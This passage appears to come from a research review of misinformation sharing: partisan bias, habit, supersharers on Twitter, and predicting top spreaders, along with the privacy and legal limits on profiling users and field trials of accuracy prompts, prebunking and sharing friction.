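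People had a lower threshold for believing statements that flattered their own team. They were assigned to teams at random, so differences in prior knowledge can't explain the result. Loyalty to a group can therefore bias belief, even when people joined it a few minutes earlier.

It is unclear how much of the bias between Democrats and Republicans has the same cause. Real party loyalty is stronger, so its effect should be larger, but people also know more about their own country's politics than about Spanish and Greek achievements, which should make the effect smaller. Participants may also have given answers that favoured their team without fully believing them. The experiments were about belief, so they support Kahan's theory more than the idea that people knowingly share falsehoods.

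### Sharing as a habit

Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, argue that explanations based on laziness and on bias both overestimate how much people deliberate before sharing. Likes and comments reward users for sharing things that attract attention. With repetition, seeing a post and its share button becomes enough to make users share it, with little thought about accuracy or politics.

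They measured habit by asking participants how much they agreed with statements such as "Sharing news on Facebook is something I do automatically". The most habitual 15% accounted for 30% to 40% of the false headlines shared. The next table gives their statistical models' predictions for people with weak and strong habits. The first two rows come from an experiment with 839 people, and the last two from a survey of 836 that used only factually correct headlines.

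| Headlines | Shared by people with weak habits | Shared by people with strong habits |
|---|---|---|
| True | 13% | 42% |
| False | 3% | 26% |
| Concordant | 21% | 45% |
| Discordant | 3% | 16% |

Ceylan and colleagues conclude that habitual sharers are less sensitive to both truth and politics. They compare odds, and by that measure the gap between sharing true and false content is about half as large for people with strong habits. In percentage points, however, that gap is larger for people with strong habits (16 points compared with 10), and so is the partisan gap (29 points compared with 18). In the paper's first study, of 200 people, habitual sharers were less discerning by both measures.

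Transparent Replications' *Report #12*, a 2025 review of the experiment with 839 people, illustrates the problem with using odds to measure discernment. Suppose one person shares five of eight true headlines and four of eight false ones, while another shares two of the true headlines and one of the false ones. Both share one more true headline than false. Yet the odds of sharing a true headline are 1.7 times the odds of sharing a false one for the first person and 2.3 times for the second, so the person who shares less looks more discerning.

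Transparent Replications also found that the model's predictions for strongly habitual sharers differed from what they did by 15 to 24 percentage points, and that no participant could score low enough to count as having "weak" habits. Ceylan and colleagues dispute how serious these problems are, saying that the predictions are nearly identical for the lowest possible score and that later studies with better quality checks gave comparable results.

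The experiment also tested an accuracy treatment, which matters more for the dispute with the inattention account. Some participants rated every headline's accuracy before deciding what to share, and this reduced sharing of false headlines from 13% to 9%. Ceylan and colleagues write that the treatment did not deter habitual sharers, but they found that its effect on discernment did not detectably depend on habit. Transparent Replications notes that this would also be true if the treatment helped everyone equally.

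A supporter of the inattention account could accept most of the habit theory. Pennycook and Rand already blame the design of social media for distracting people from accuracy, and habit would explain why the distraction persists. The two accounts differ mainly over the remedy, because a brief reminder about accuracy is unlikely to undo a habit formed over years.

In a final experiment with 601 people, Ceylan and colleagues tried to train better habits. Participants decided whether to share each of 80 headlines. One group earned points for sharing true headlines and leaving false ones alone, another earned points for the reverse, and a third earned nothing. The researchers then removed the rewards and asked everyone to share 16 new headlines as they normally would.

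| Training | True headlines shared afterwards | False headlines shared afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for accuracy | 66% | 24% |
| No rewards | 40% | 24% |
| Rewards for misinformation | 54% | 33% |

Rewards for accuracy greatly improved discernment, but only because people shared more true headlines. They shared as many false ones as they did without training. All three groups rated sharing accurate news as similarly important, which suggests that training changed their behaviour without changing their stated goals. But the feedback after each choice may also have taught people to recognise false headlines or kept accuracy on their minds, so the lasting improvement need not have been a habit.

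### Can attention be separated from motive?

These explanations become harder to tell apart if motives influence what people pay attention to. Suppose a woman checks the plausibility of 80% of stories that favour the other party, but only 30% of those that favour her own. She recognises every false story she checks and shares everything except the stories she recognises as false. She will then share 70% of false stories that favour her party and 20% of those that favour the other.

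She shares friendly falsehoods because she doesn't think about accuracy, as the inattention account holds, but she fails to think about it because she likes what the stories say. A prompt that made her check 80% of friendly stories would cut her sharing of false ones from 70% to 20%, and Pennycook and colleagues would attribute all the sharing it prevented to inattention. They would be right about the immediate cause, but the underlying cause would still be her partisanship, which would probably draw her attention away from accuracy again once the prompt wore off.

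Attention and motive can therefore both matter, though the debate often treats them as alternatives. An experiment could still change one while holding the other constant by randomly assigning people to teams and showing them unfamiliar stories, each with a small symbol indicating whether it was true. Everyone would first have to pass a test on what the symbols meant, to rule out confusion.

Half of the participants would earn money whenever teammates liked a story they shared. In a separate split, half would see the symbol fill the screen for two seconds before they could share, and the other half would see an irrelevant picture for the same length of time. Participants would not have to tell a researcher that a story was false, so embarrassment would matter less than in experiments that ask for accuracy ratings. An eye tracker could record whether people looked at the small symbols. The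 table gives invented sharing rates for false stories that flatter a participant's team.

| Explanation | No reward, small symbol | No reward, large symbol | Reward, small symbol | Reward, large symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People overlook accuracy, whatever the reward | 30% | 15% | 30% | 15% |
| People knowingly share falsehoods for the reward | 30% | 30% | 45% | 45% |
| The reward draws attention away from accuracy | 30% | 15% | 45% | 15% |
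| Attention and reward each matter separately | 30% | 15% | 45% | 30% |

The third and fourth explanations differ only in the last column. If the reward works by distracting people, it should stop mattering once they can't miss the symbol. The eye tracker would provide a second test. If the third explanation is right, people hoping for likes should look less often at the symbols on flattering stories.

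Rathje and colleagues' second experiment came closest to this design. It offered participants payment for accuracy, for predicting their party's reaction, for both or for neither. Each payment affected truth discernment, and the effect of one did not detectably depend on the other, which resembles the last row. But the experiment measured belief better than sharing, and paying people to work out what their party likes makes them think about their party as well as giving them a reason to please it.

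## The few users who do most of the sharing, and whether they can be predicted, 2019 to 2026

Nearly all the experiments described so far give every participant equal weight. But on real platforms, a tiny number of accounts post most of the links to false-news sites, and the people behind these accounts may differ greatly from the average survey respondent.

### Sharing during the 2016 election

Two studies published in January 2019 measured this concentration during the 2016 US election. Guess, Nagler and Tucker (2019), in *Less than you think*, asked people in a YouGov survey for temporary access to their Facebook profiles, and matched 1,191 of them to their posts. Only 8.5% had posted a link to a site on a list of fake-news publishers. Of these 101 people, 63 had posted one such story, and only four had posted between 11 and 50 each. Together, those four posted somewhere between a sixth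 and just over half of all the fake-news stories in the sample.

Age was the most consistent predictor. Guess and colleagues found that people over 65 shared nearly seven times as many fake-news articles as the youngest group, after controlling for ideology, education and how many links people posted overall. The researchers could not tell whether people knew the stories they shared were false.

Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched voter registration records to 16,442 Twitter accounts. They counted links to sites that look like news outlets but lack the editorial checks that make news reliable. About 16 accounts, or 0.1% of the total, posted 79.8% of those links. The median account in this group tweeted 71 times a day, while the median account overall tweeted once every ten days. Grinberg and colleagues suspected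 that many accounts in the group were "cyborgs", run by a person with some help from automated posting software.

They then looked at everyone except these extreme accounts. Users were about as likely to share a source that suited their politics whether or not it was a fake-news site, and liberals and conservatives shared such sources at similar rates. This resembles the surveys in which political match affected sharing more than truth did. It also suggests that conservatives shared more fake news in 2016 partly because more of it appeared in their feeds.

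### The 2,107 supersharers of 2020

Sixteen accounts are too few to show what such people are like. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, therefore used a much larger panel of 664,391 registered US voters who were active on Twitter around the 2020 election. Between August and November, 80% of the panel's political links to fake-news sites came from the 2,107 people who posted the most of them, or 0.3% of the panel. The researchers call these people supersharers. For other political news, the top 11,199 people posted 80% of the links.

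The next table combines figures from the paper and its *Supplementary Materials*.

| | Supersharers | Heaviest sharers of other political news | Random sample of the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political links per day | 15.9 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Links to fake-news sites per day | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Retweets as a share of all tweets | 75% | 60% | 33% |
| Average age | 58 | 51 | 41 |
| Women | 59% | 53% | 50% |
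| Registered Republicans | 38% | 10% | 14% |

The paper's main text gives the Republican share of supersharers as 64%, probably because that figure leaves out voters with no recorded party. Women were over-represented only among the Republican supersharers.

About 5.2% of the panel followed at least one supersharer. For the average follower, supersharers supplied 24.4% of the fake news available from the accounts they followed, and for 11.3% of followers they were the only source of it. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues could not see what followers read, so these figures describe what they might have seen.

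The supersharers do not seem to have been automated. They posted at the same times of day as other people and were no more likely to use apps that can post automatically. Botometer, a widely used program for detecting automated accounts, gave some of them high scores, but those scores were unreliable. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues examined a sample that the program had rated at 0.7 or above, which should mean that at least 70% were automated, but only 7.1% looked as if they might be. Only about 6% of the supersharers' tweets were original posts, and the simplest explanation for their output is that they retweeted by hand, day after day.

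Not every link to a fake-news site leads to a false story. The researchers checked 50 such links at random and could trace the main claim of 17 (34%) to a falsehood that fact-checkers had already identified. For links to other sites, the figure was 1 in 50. Fake-news sites supplied about 7% of the political news the panel shared on an average day. If both samples were typical, every 100 political links would include about 2.4 known falsehoods from fake-news sites and 1.9 from all other sites. The 1.9 estimate depends on a single article, so it could easily be far too high or too low. But it shows why supersharers might account for 80% of links to fake-news sites and a much smaller proportion of falsehoods.

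### What survey experiments can say about supersharers

A random sample of 1,000 people from this panel would include about three supersharers. The 26,863 participants in Pennycook and Rand's 20 pooled experiments would include about 85 if they resembled the panel, but nobody knows whether they did. People who spend hours a day retweeting might be especially hard to recruit, or they might be especially likely to take online surveys.

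The private-message experiment on Twitter came closer, but its users rarely linked to fake news sites, and Baribi-Bartov and colleagues did not count Breitbart as one.

The concentration of sharing among a few users affects estimates of why people share false content. Pennycook and colleagues attributed 15.8% of false sharing to preference. If that figure is right for ordinary users, and they post 20% of the false content while supersharers post the other 80%, the overall figure depends mostly on why supersharers share. Preference would account for 3% of all false sharing if supersharers never knowingly share falsehoods, and 83% if they always do. The survey can't narrow that range, however well designed it was.

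Baribi-Bartov and colleagues do not know whether supersharers are political activists, people who spread falsehoods by accident, or people who intend to mislead. Rapid retweeting could reflect habit or inattention, and in the private-message experiment the improvement was in retweets without comment. Posting 16 political links a day for four months could equally be campaigning. To find out, researchers would need to identify supersharers and then persuade enough of them to take part in experiments.

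### Bluesky and AI-written posts

Sharing was similarly concentrated on Bluesky, a newer platform. Nogara, Samieyan Sahneh and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky*, studied eight weeks around the site's public launch in February 2024. Links to low-credibility news sites made up only 0.08% of posts. Ten accounts, or 1.8% of those that posted any such link, posted 62% of these links. With so few accounts, one unusually busy user could change the result considerably.

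A few accounts also post most of the AI-written text. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, analysed 24.7 million posts about the US election from July to September 2024. They estimated that AI had written 1.4% of the posts, using a program they trained on human tweets from 2020 and imitations of those tweets by four language models. About 3% of the people who had posted any AI-written text posted 80% of it. AI-generated images were more common, and about 10% of the people who had posted any of them posted 80% of them.

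As a share of all users, the people who posted most of the AI text were about as small a group as those who posted most of the fake news. In Chen and colleagues' data, 3% of the users who had posted AI text posted 80% of it. Only 5.5% of users had posted any, so that 3% was less than 0.2% of all users. In 2016, 0.1% of everyone in the panel posted 80% of the fake-news links. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI content is less concentrated than fake news, but they compare that 0.1% with the 3%, which is a share only of users who had posted AI text.

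Detection errors could affect this estimate. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of human-written posts, more than a third of the posts it labelled as AI-written would have been written by humans. A few prolific people with an unusually formal or repetitive style could then look like major sources of AI text.

The people who spread AI-written posts may not be the people who spread fake news. Chen and colleagues identified 175 accounts whose AI-written posts other users often retweeted, but did not measure whether those posts were true. Of the 151 still active accounts with clear politics, 77 leaned right and 74 leaned left, whereas most of the fake-news supersharers of 2020 were Republicans. AI text was also usually a small part of what these users posted. The two studies cover different years and define their groups differently, but they give little reason to expect that a list of people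 who post AI text would also identify the people who spread falsehoods.

### Using last month to predict next month

A platform that wants to prevent harm from heavy sharers has to identify them in advance. The simplest method is to assume that people will keep sharing as they have been. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues tested this by identifying the 1,639 people who had posted 80% of the panel's fake-news links in August 2020. Of these, 1,421 were also among the final 2,107 supersharers, but this overlap makes the method look better than it is because the final group's totals include August. In a fairer test, which counts only links posted from September to November, the 1,639 people made up 0.25% of the panel and posted 67% of its fake-news links.

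Verdolotti, Luceri and Giordano (2025), in *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior*, compared more elaborate methods. They used two collections of tweets about COVID-19, one in Italian with about 52,000 users and one in several languages with about 130,000. Links counted as low-credibility if the rating company NewsGuard gave the site 39 or less out of 100. They calculated each user's scores from the earliest 80% of retweets and tested them on the remaining 20%.

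Two of the scores describe amplifiers. The repost count is the number of low-credibility posts a user has reshared. The early-reposter index gives more credit to people who reshare a post before others do. If N people reshared a post and the user was number r among them, the user gets

N − r + 1

points, and the index is the average over all the low-credibility posts the user reshared. For a post with 100 reshares, the third person to share it gets 98 points and the last gets 1.

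Other scores measure how widely a user's own posts spread. The influence score is the total number of reshares of a user's low-credibility posts. The h-index, originally a measure of scientists' careers, is the largest number h for which the user has h posts with at least h reshares each. Someone whose posts received 50, 6, 3 and 2 reshares has an influence score of 61 but an h-index of only 3, because one widely reshared post can't raise the h-index much.

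Verdolotti and colleagues made both of these time-aware, so that recent behaviour counts for more. For the h-index they divided the data into periods of 14 days and updated each user's score with

T(now) = 0.5 × T(previous) + 0.5 × H(now)

where H(now) is the h-index for the latest period alone. A user with h-indices of 8, 4 and 2 in three successive periods ends with a score of 4. A user who goes from 2 to 4 to 8 ends with 5.5, although the ordinary average is the same for both.

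The last two scores are meant to detect coordination. The researchers linked users who reshared the same posts, with stronger links between users who behaved more similarly. One score measures how central a user is in the resulting network, and the other measures the strength of the user's strongest link. The researchers then gave six of these scores to a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

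The researchers compared the methods by calculating how much low-credibility resharing in the test period would have disappeared if a platform had removed each method's top-ranked users.

| Method | Italian, top 10 | Italian, top 100 | Italian, top 1,000 | Multilingual, top 10 | Multilingual, top 100 | Multilingual, top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 45.8% | 62.3% | 81.8% | 46.8% | 68.6% | 81.5% |
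| Time-aware h-index | 45.8% | 60.0% | 82.4% | 45.2% | 66.2% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary h-index | 40.4% | 66.7% | 81.7% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 83.7% |
| Time-aware influence score | 40.3% | 65.8% | 83.9% | 49.5% | 69.5% | 84.8% |
| Ordinary influence score | 40.4% | 66.9% | 82.7% | 49.0% | 70.7% | 85.1% |

All five methods work well, which is the main result. Removing the ten highest-ranked users out of tens of thousands would have eliminated 40% to 51% of the later resharing. Verdolotti and colleagues prefer the random forest and the time-aware h-index. The random forest ranked users most accurately, scoring 0.904 in the Italian data (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.821 for the ordinary influence score. But a platform probably cares more about how much resharing it can prevent than about the exact order of users. In both datasets, choosing 100 users to remove by adding up past reshares would have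 prevented more resharing than choosing them with the random forest.

The scores for amplifiers and coordinated accounts did worse on their own. Counting reposts worked better than rewarding early ones, and a central position in the network was a better predictor than a single very strong link. In the random forest, however, the repost count influenced predictions most overall. The popularity of users' own posts mattered most for the top ten places, while reposting mattered most between places 100 and 1,000.

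This seems to conflict with the finding that supersharers mostly retweet because the two teams counted different things. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues counted the links each person posted. Verdolotti and colleagues also credited authors with every reshare by someone else, so a person whose post is reshared 1,000 times scores 1,000, while each resharer scores 1. This method puts popular authors at the top. Defenders would therefore miss some of the people who start false stories if they looked only for amplifiers, and many of the people who reshare those stories if they looked only for popular authors.

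Both tests also assume that nothing else changes when an account disappears, but its owner might open another, or someone else might post the same story. New accounts were a smaller problem in the COVID-19 data, where users who first appeared in the test period accounted for 3% to 5% of the resharing that no method could have prevented.

### Would psychological tests improve the predictions?

Verdolotti and colleagues used only behaviour on the platform, so they did not test whether the cognitive reflection test or a measure of partisan hostility would have improved their predictions. Cognitive reflection scores would probably add little, since earlier studies found them at best weakly related to what people tweet. Partisan hostility was a better predictor, but much of its effect should already be visible in what hostile partisans have posted.

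A direct test would give the puzzles to a large group of users, predict their sharing from past behaviour alone, and then check whether adding their puzzle scores improved the predictions for later months. This would be expensive, because at the 2020 rate researchers would have to test about 32,000 randomly chosen people to include 100 supersharers. A platform also could not easily make all its users take the test, and anyone who wanted to avoid attention could look up the answers.

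Traits might be more useful for new accounts, which have no history. They might also help a platform decide how to respond to someone it has already identified, since a reminder about accuracy should work better on someone careless than on someone who wants to mislead.

### A classifier's mistakes on the 2020 panel

Supersharers are so rare that even an apparently accurate classifier would mostly flag the wrong people. Suppose a program finds 80% of the 2,107 supersharers and wrongly flags only 1% of the other 662,284 people in the panel. It would flag

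0.80 × 2,107 ≈ 1,686 supersharers

0.01 × 662,284 ≈ 6,623 other people

Its precision would be 1,686 ÷ (1,686 + 6,623), or about 20%, so four out of five people it flagged would not be supersharers. To reach 80% precision with the same recall, the program could wrongly flag at most about 420 people, or 0.06% of those who are not supersharers.

Past sharing can meet that standard, at least on the figures from August 2020. Of the 1,639 people that method picked out, 218 were missing from the final list, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.03% and a precision of 87%. The overlap in dates makes this result look better than it should, too. Still, a rule based on what people have posted is much more precise than one based on traits such as party registration. Treating every registered Republican in the panel as a likely supersharer would flag about 93,000 people and be right about 800 of them,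 a precision of less than 1%. Adding age and sex would narrow the group, but most older Republican women on Twitter were not supersharers.

Some mistakes would matter less than others, because the people just below the cut-off also post many links to fake-news sites and a platform might not mind flagging them. The 6,623 people wrongly flagged in the example could be people like these, or they could have posted hundreds of links to reputable newspapers and happened to resemble heavy sharers of fake news in the program's data. A single precision figure doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

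### Neutral rules with unequal results

Because supersharers lean Republican, any effective method of finding them will affect Republicans more, even if it uses no information about party. Based on the registration figures in the table above, a perfect detector would flag 0.86% of registered Republicans, nearly four times the 0.23% it would flag among everyone else.

In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (2024), Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, including Pennycook and Rand, argue that differences in what users shared may explain why Twitter suspended more conservatives. They followed 9,000 politically active users during the 2020 election and found that those who appeared conservative or pro-Trump were substantially more likely to be suspended. These users had also shared many more links to low-quality news sites, so the unequal suspensions are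 not enough to show that Twitter's rules were biased.

Calling a site "low-quality" may itself be a political judgement. Reason, a libertarian magazine, raised the question of what counts as misinformation when it reported the findings. Mosleh and colleagues anticipated this objection by asking ordinary people to rate the sites. According to Slashdot's summary, *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*, conservatives shared more links to untrustworthy sites even when only Republicans rated the sites.

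Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, also avoided expert judgement, but used Community Notes, a system on X that shows a note only if users who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Among the posts that these notes marked as misleading, 2.3 times as many were by Republicans as by Democrats, although Republicans were not meaningfully over-represented on the platform.

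These results make it hard to argue that left-leaning fact-checkers account for the whole difference, but they don't show that every rule is fair. A list of bad websites could still miss the forms that misinformation takes on the left, and Baribi-Bartov and colleagues consider it an open question whether the organisations that rate news sites have a systematic political bias. Even a neutral rule could carry a disproportionate punishment.

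A classifier can flag more Republicans than Democrats without wrongly flagging innocent Republicans at a higher rate. If the classifier described earlier wrongly flags 1% of innocent people in each party, innocent Republicans have no special reason to complain. But if it learns that Republicans are more likely to be supersharers and uses party as a clue, it might wrongly flag 3% of innocent Republicans and 0.7% of other innocent people, which could still average 1% overall. People who had shared nothing false would then be more than four times as likely to be flagged if they were Republicans. A platform can check for this only if it knows or estimates users' politics, which creates a privacy problem.

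### Speech, privacy and European law

Removing a supersharer would also remove a great deal of ordinary political speech. The average supersharer posted 16 political links a day, 13 of them to sites that Baribi-Bartov and colleagues did not consider fake. If the rates in their two samples of 50 links apply, only about one of the 16 contained a falsehood that fact-checkers had identified. Someone could reasonably think this is enough to justify slowing down the account's retweets but far from enough to justify a ban. Verdolotti and colleagues recommend using rankings like theirs to help human moderators decide what to review, with audits and a right of appeal, and not to trigger automatic penalties.

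Privacy objections depend on what information the method uses. Counting a person's public retweets reveals little that followers can't already see. Matching accounts to voter records, as the researchers did, adds a person's age, party and neighbourhood. Using psychological scores would be even more intrusive.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, defines profiling broadly enough to cover automated predictions of what a user will do. Article 9 prohibits processing personal data that reveals political opinions unless an exception applies, such as when the person has given explicit consent, the person has clearly made the information public, or the processing serves a substantial public interest set out in law. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone.

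Leaving party out of the model may not avoid these rules. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the special protection extends to data from which sensitive facts can be inferred, and a long list of partisan links is strong evidence of a person's politics. A platform could argue that users made their views public by tweeting them, but this argument would be much weaker for private messages or browsing history.

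The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, prohibits platforms from targeting advertisements through profiling that uses political opinions. This would complicate Pennycook and Rand's suggestion of using advertisements to send accuracy prompts to people who visit known misinformation sites, if those visits reveal their politics. Targeting adults by age would not raise the same difficulty. The act also requires platforms to give reasons when they restrict users for breaking their rules, and to involve people in deciding complaints. It obliges the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, so they can't ignore the accounts that spread the most false content. A platform would find it far easier to defend restricting someone who had posted 300 links to fake-news sites than someone whose age, party and friends suggested that they might do so.

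## Trials of measures aimed at users, 2021 to 2026

A platform that knows which users are likely to spread false content can try to influence their choices with reminders or advice, make sharing slower, or suspend their accounts. Accuracy reminders work only on people who care about accuracy, whereas suspensions stop both careless and cynical users.

### Accuracy prompts as advertisements

The 2021 experiment with private messages on Twitter involved only a few thousand users. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024) used advertisements to send accuracy prompts to far more people. It came out as a working paper, and in August 2026 the Kellogg School of Management, where one co-author works, still listed it without a journal.

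Researchers at Meta ran the first trial on about 33 million American Facebook users in January and February 2023. They deliberately included about 350,000 people who had repeatedly shared posts that fact-checkers had labelled as misinformation. Over three weeks, prompts replaced an average of 3.2 advertisements per person in the treatment group, while the control group saw ordinary advertisements. Some prompts gave tips for thinking critically before sharing, and others were nine-second videos about emotional language. The researchers counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a representative group of users or Facebook's own classifier had flagged it.

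Among people who had shared misinformation in the week before the trial, the first prompt made them 2.6% less likely to share any in the following hour. The absolute change was tiny because few people share misinformation in any given hour. The published estimates imply that the prompt reduced the number who did from about 219 to about 213 in every 10,000. Over the full three weeks, the prompts had no detectable effect. This may be partly because the trial measured whether people shared any misinformation, not how much, so someone who shared nine false posts instead of ten was counted the same way.

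Academic researchers ran the Twitter trial between October 2021 and April 2022. Their main analysis combines three experiments with 75,763 very active users. Some had linked to low-quality news sites, some had posted about the "deep state", and some, mostly Canadians, had used hashtags associated with an anti-vaccination protest in Ottawa. The campaign showed users about three prompts a day for at least eight days, and drew the prompts from 50 videos so that users would not learn to ignore them.

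The treatment group retweeted 3.7% less low-quality content than the control group, but only about 60% of the treatment group saw a prompt. Since the prompts could not have affected the rest directly, Lin and colleagues attribute the whole reduction to those who saw one, and estimate that these people shared 6.3% less low-quality content.

A fourth Twitter experiment covered 81,290 less active users who had shared low-quality links in the past but not recently. The next table converts the published estimates to percentages. The Facebook rows show the change in the proportion of people who shared any misinformation, and the Twitter rows show the change in the amount of low-quality content.

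| Users | Period | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, had shared misinformation the week before | First hour | −2.6% | −4.4% to −0.8% |
| Facebook, had not | First hour | −0.3% | −3.0% to 2.5% |
| Twitter, recent sharers | 8 to 22 days | −3.7% | −6.0% to −1.3% |
| Twitter, no recent sharing | 12 days | 1.6% | −0.6% to 3.9% |
| Twitter, all four experiments | 8 to 22 days | −0.8% | −2.5% to 0.8% |

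Lin and colleagues leave the fourth Twitter experiment out of their main result because, they argue, a prompt can reduce misinformation only among people who would otherwise share it. That is reasonable, and the fourth experiment's result differed significantly from the other three. But the effect is no longer detectable when all four experiments are combined. On Facebook, only about 7 in 10,000 people who had not shared misinformation the week before would have shared any in the hour after the first prompt, so the trial can't rule out that the prompt reduced their sharing by a similar percentage.

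To use prompts efficiently, a platform therefore has to identify who has been sharing misinformation, which is a mild form of amplifier profiling. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that people may see this targeting as discriminatory, although a prompt does not stop anyone from posting.

### What small effects imply about inattention

The trials support the inattention account in one respect. Neither trial detected a fall in other kinds of sharing, which would be expected if the prompts had only made people nervous about posting. On both platforms, the reduction in misinformation was significantly larger than any change in other posts. Facebook users who received prompts also reported thinking more about whether posts were accurate.

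The Twitter evidence is weaker, because the proportion of low-quality tweets did not detectably change. The Canadian experiment mainly measured how often people used protest hashtags, and someone can support a protest without sharing anything false. Lin and colleagues report similar results when they count links to low-quality sites instead.

Many people scroll past advertisements without looking, so inattention could cause more of false sharing than the 2.6% reduction suggests. If a quarter of users noticed the prompt and it cut their false sharing by 10%, as in the pooled surveys, the overall reduction would be 2.5%. A prompt that fills the screen might reduce sharing more, but it would also annoy more people.

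On Twitter, the effect did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. It also did not vary detectably with how much misinformation people had shared before, but the estimate pointed towards weaker effects among heavier sharers. If the prompts reduced sharing by 3.7% for someone who had posted four low-quality items the week before, the same estimate would imply almost no reduction for someone who had posted 25. This difference may be due to chance, but if it is real, prompts would have the least effect on supersharers.

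The effect on Twitter did not detectably fade during the campaign. Combined with the result on Facebook, where people saw only about one prompt a week, this suggests that reminders have to be frequent.

### Reminders and lessons

People who can't recognise a false story need more than a reminder. In *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*, Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2023) tested reminders and other measures on people recruited through Facebook advertisements. A chatbot on Facebook Messenger showed each participant two true and two false posts about preventing or curing COVID-19, gave them one or more treatments, and then showed them four more posts. After each post, it asked whether they wanted to share it publicly on their Facebook timeline or privately through Messenger.

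In the first stage, with 4,761 people, the researchers tried 40 combinations of treatments and no treatment. An algorithm gradually assigned more people to whatever had worked best for earlier participants like them. The second stage compared the most promising treatments on 10,531 new participants.

| Treatment | Change in willingness to share false posts (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
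| Accuracy prompt | −2.3 | −4.2 to −0.4 |
| Facebook's tips for spotting misinformation | −2.0 | −4.1 to 0.2 |
| Fact-check labels | −0.6 | −2.8 to 1.6 |
| Links to related articles | 0.8 | −1.4 to 3.0 |

Without treatment, people were willing to share 46.6% of the false posts. The accuracy prompt reduced this by about 5% and did not detectably change their willingness to share true posts.

In the control group, people with low digital literacy were willing to share 51.5% of false posts, compared with 41.4% for people with high digital literacy. Men were also more willing to share them, as were supporters of the governing party.

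Offer-Westort and colleagues used the first-stage data to predict whether the accuracy prompt or the tips would work better for each person. They estimate that giving everyone the better of the two would have cut willingness to share false posts by 3.3 percentage points, or 7%. About a fifth of participants would have received the tips. This group was less digitally literate, slightly older and more likely to support the governing party than the rest. People in it were willing to share 49.0% of false posts after the tips and 55.5% after the prompt.

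This pattern suggests that inattention is a bigger problem for some people and confusion for others. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis and did not use this rule to assign treatments. They did use a more complicated rule to choose among four treatments, but it worked no better than giving everyone the accuracy prompt. The participants had volunteered for a paid survey and stated only their intentions.

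Participants in the control group were less willing to share false posts publicly (38.7%) than privately (41.9%), but more willing to share true posts publicly. This means many people paid some attention to accuracy even without a prompt. It also fits the theory of Guriev and colleagues that people share with their reputations in mind.

The experiments in *Unbundling digital media literacy tips* (2026) tested each tip separately. Nearly every tip made people more discerning about what they would share, but only tips that drew attention to a post's source helped them judge whether the post was accurate. This is further evidence that tips work partly as reminders.

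Prebunking, which teaches people about misleading techniques before they encounter them, may have longer-lasting effects than reminders do. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of an Instagram advertising campaign was still detectable five months later. People who had seen the campaign also followed a link to further information more often, although this doesn't show that they shared fewer falsehoods.

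### Asking people to follow better sources

*Follow Nudges without Budges* (Kurek, Budak and colleagues, 2025) tried to get people to follow reliable health accounts on X, formerly Twitter, because they would keep seeing those accounts' posts, whereas the effect of a reminder soon wears off. In February 2025 the study showed advertisements to followers of five large accounts that had spread false health stories. Two advertisements recommended the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and two recommended Those Nerdy Girls, a group of scientists who explain health research. One advertisement in each pair was neutral, and the other urged people to "break the bubble and explore something new".

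X displayed the advertisements 28,582 times, possibly more than once to the same person, and people clicked on them 296 times, a click rate of 1.04%. The persuasive advertisement for the CDC had the highest rate, 1.56%. Those Nerdy Girls gained three followers, at about $164 each. The CDC declined to share its list of followers, so the researchers don't know how many it gained.

Kurek and colleagues conclude that misinformation networks resist this kind of advertising. The advertising was expensive, but its low click rate is weak evidence of special resistance, because users on X typically click on advertisements 0.8% to 1% of the time. The trial also had no comparison group of ordinary users, who might have been just as uninterested in following a health account.

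In a follow-up survey of 400 X users who were sceptical of vaccines or mistrusted science, many said they rarely act on advertisements. Many also distrusted the CDC, and others had never heard of Those Nerdy Girls. A reminder about accuracy is unlikely to help people who think the CDC is inaccurate. If such people share false health claims, they may be confused rather than inattentive.

### Making sharing slower

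Platforms can also add friction, meaning small obstacles to sharing, such as a screen suggesting that people read an article before they pass it on. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023) describes online experiments with a more demanding obstacle, in which people were less likely to share false headlines if they first had to explain why a headline was true or false. This task slows people down and also makes them think about accuracy, so the experiments don't show whether the delay or the thinking reduced sharing.

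Guriev and colleagues tested the two more separately in their 2022 experiment. The extra click only slightly reduced the sharing of false tweets and had no effect on the sharing of true ones. Another group saw a message that asked them to think carefully and reminded them that a lot of false news circulates on social media. In that group, 16.5% shared a false tweet, compared with 28% of people who received no treatment, and about 38% shared a true one, compared with 30%.

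The warning therefore had a much larger effect than the click, which suggests that delay alone is not the main reason such measures work. But the rise in true sharing may be partly due to the experiment's design, because participants could share only one of the four tweets. Total sharing fell only from about 58% to 55%, so most people who gave up a false tweet may have picked a true one instead. On a real platform they could share both, and a warning might not increase the sharing of true news as much.

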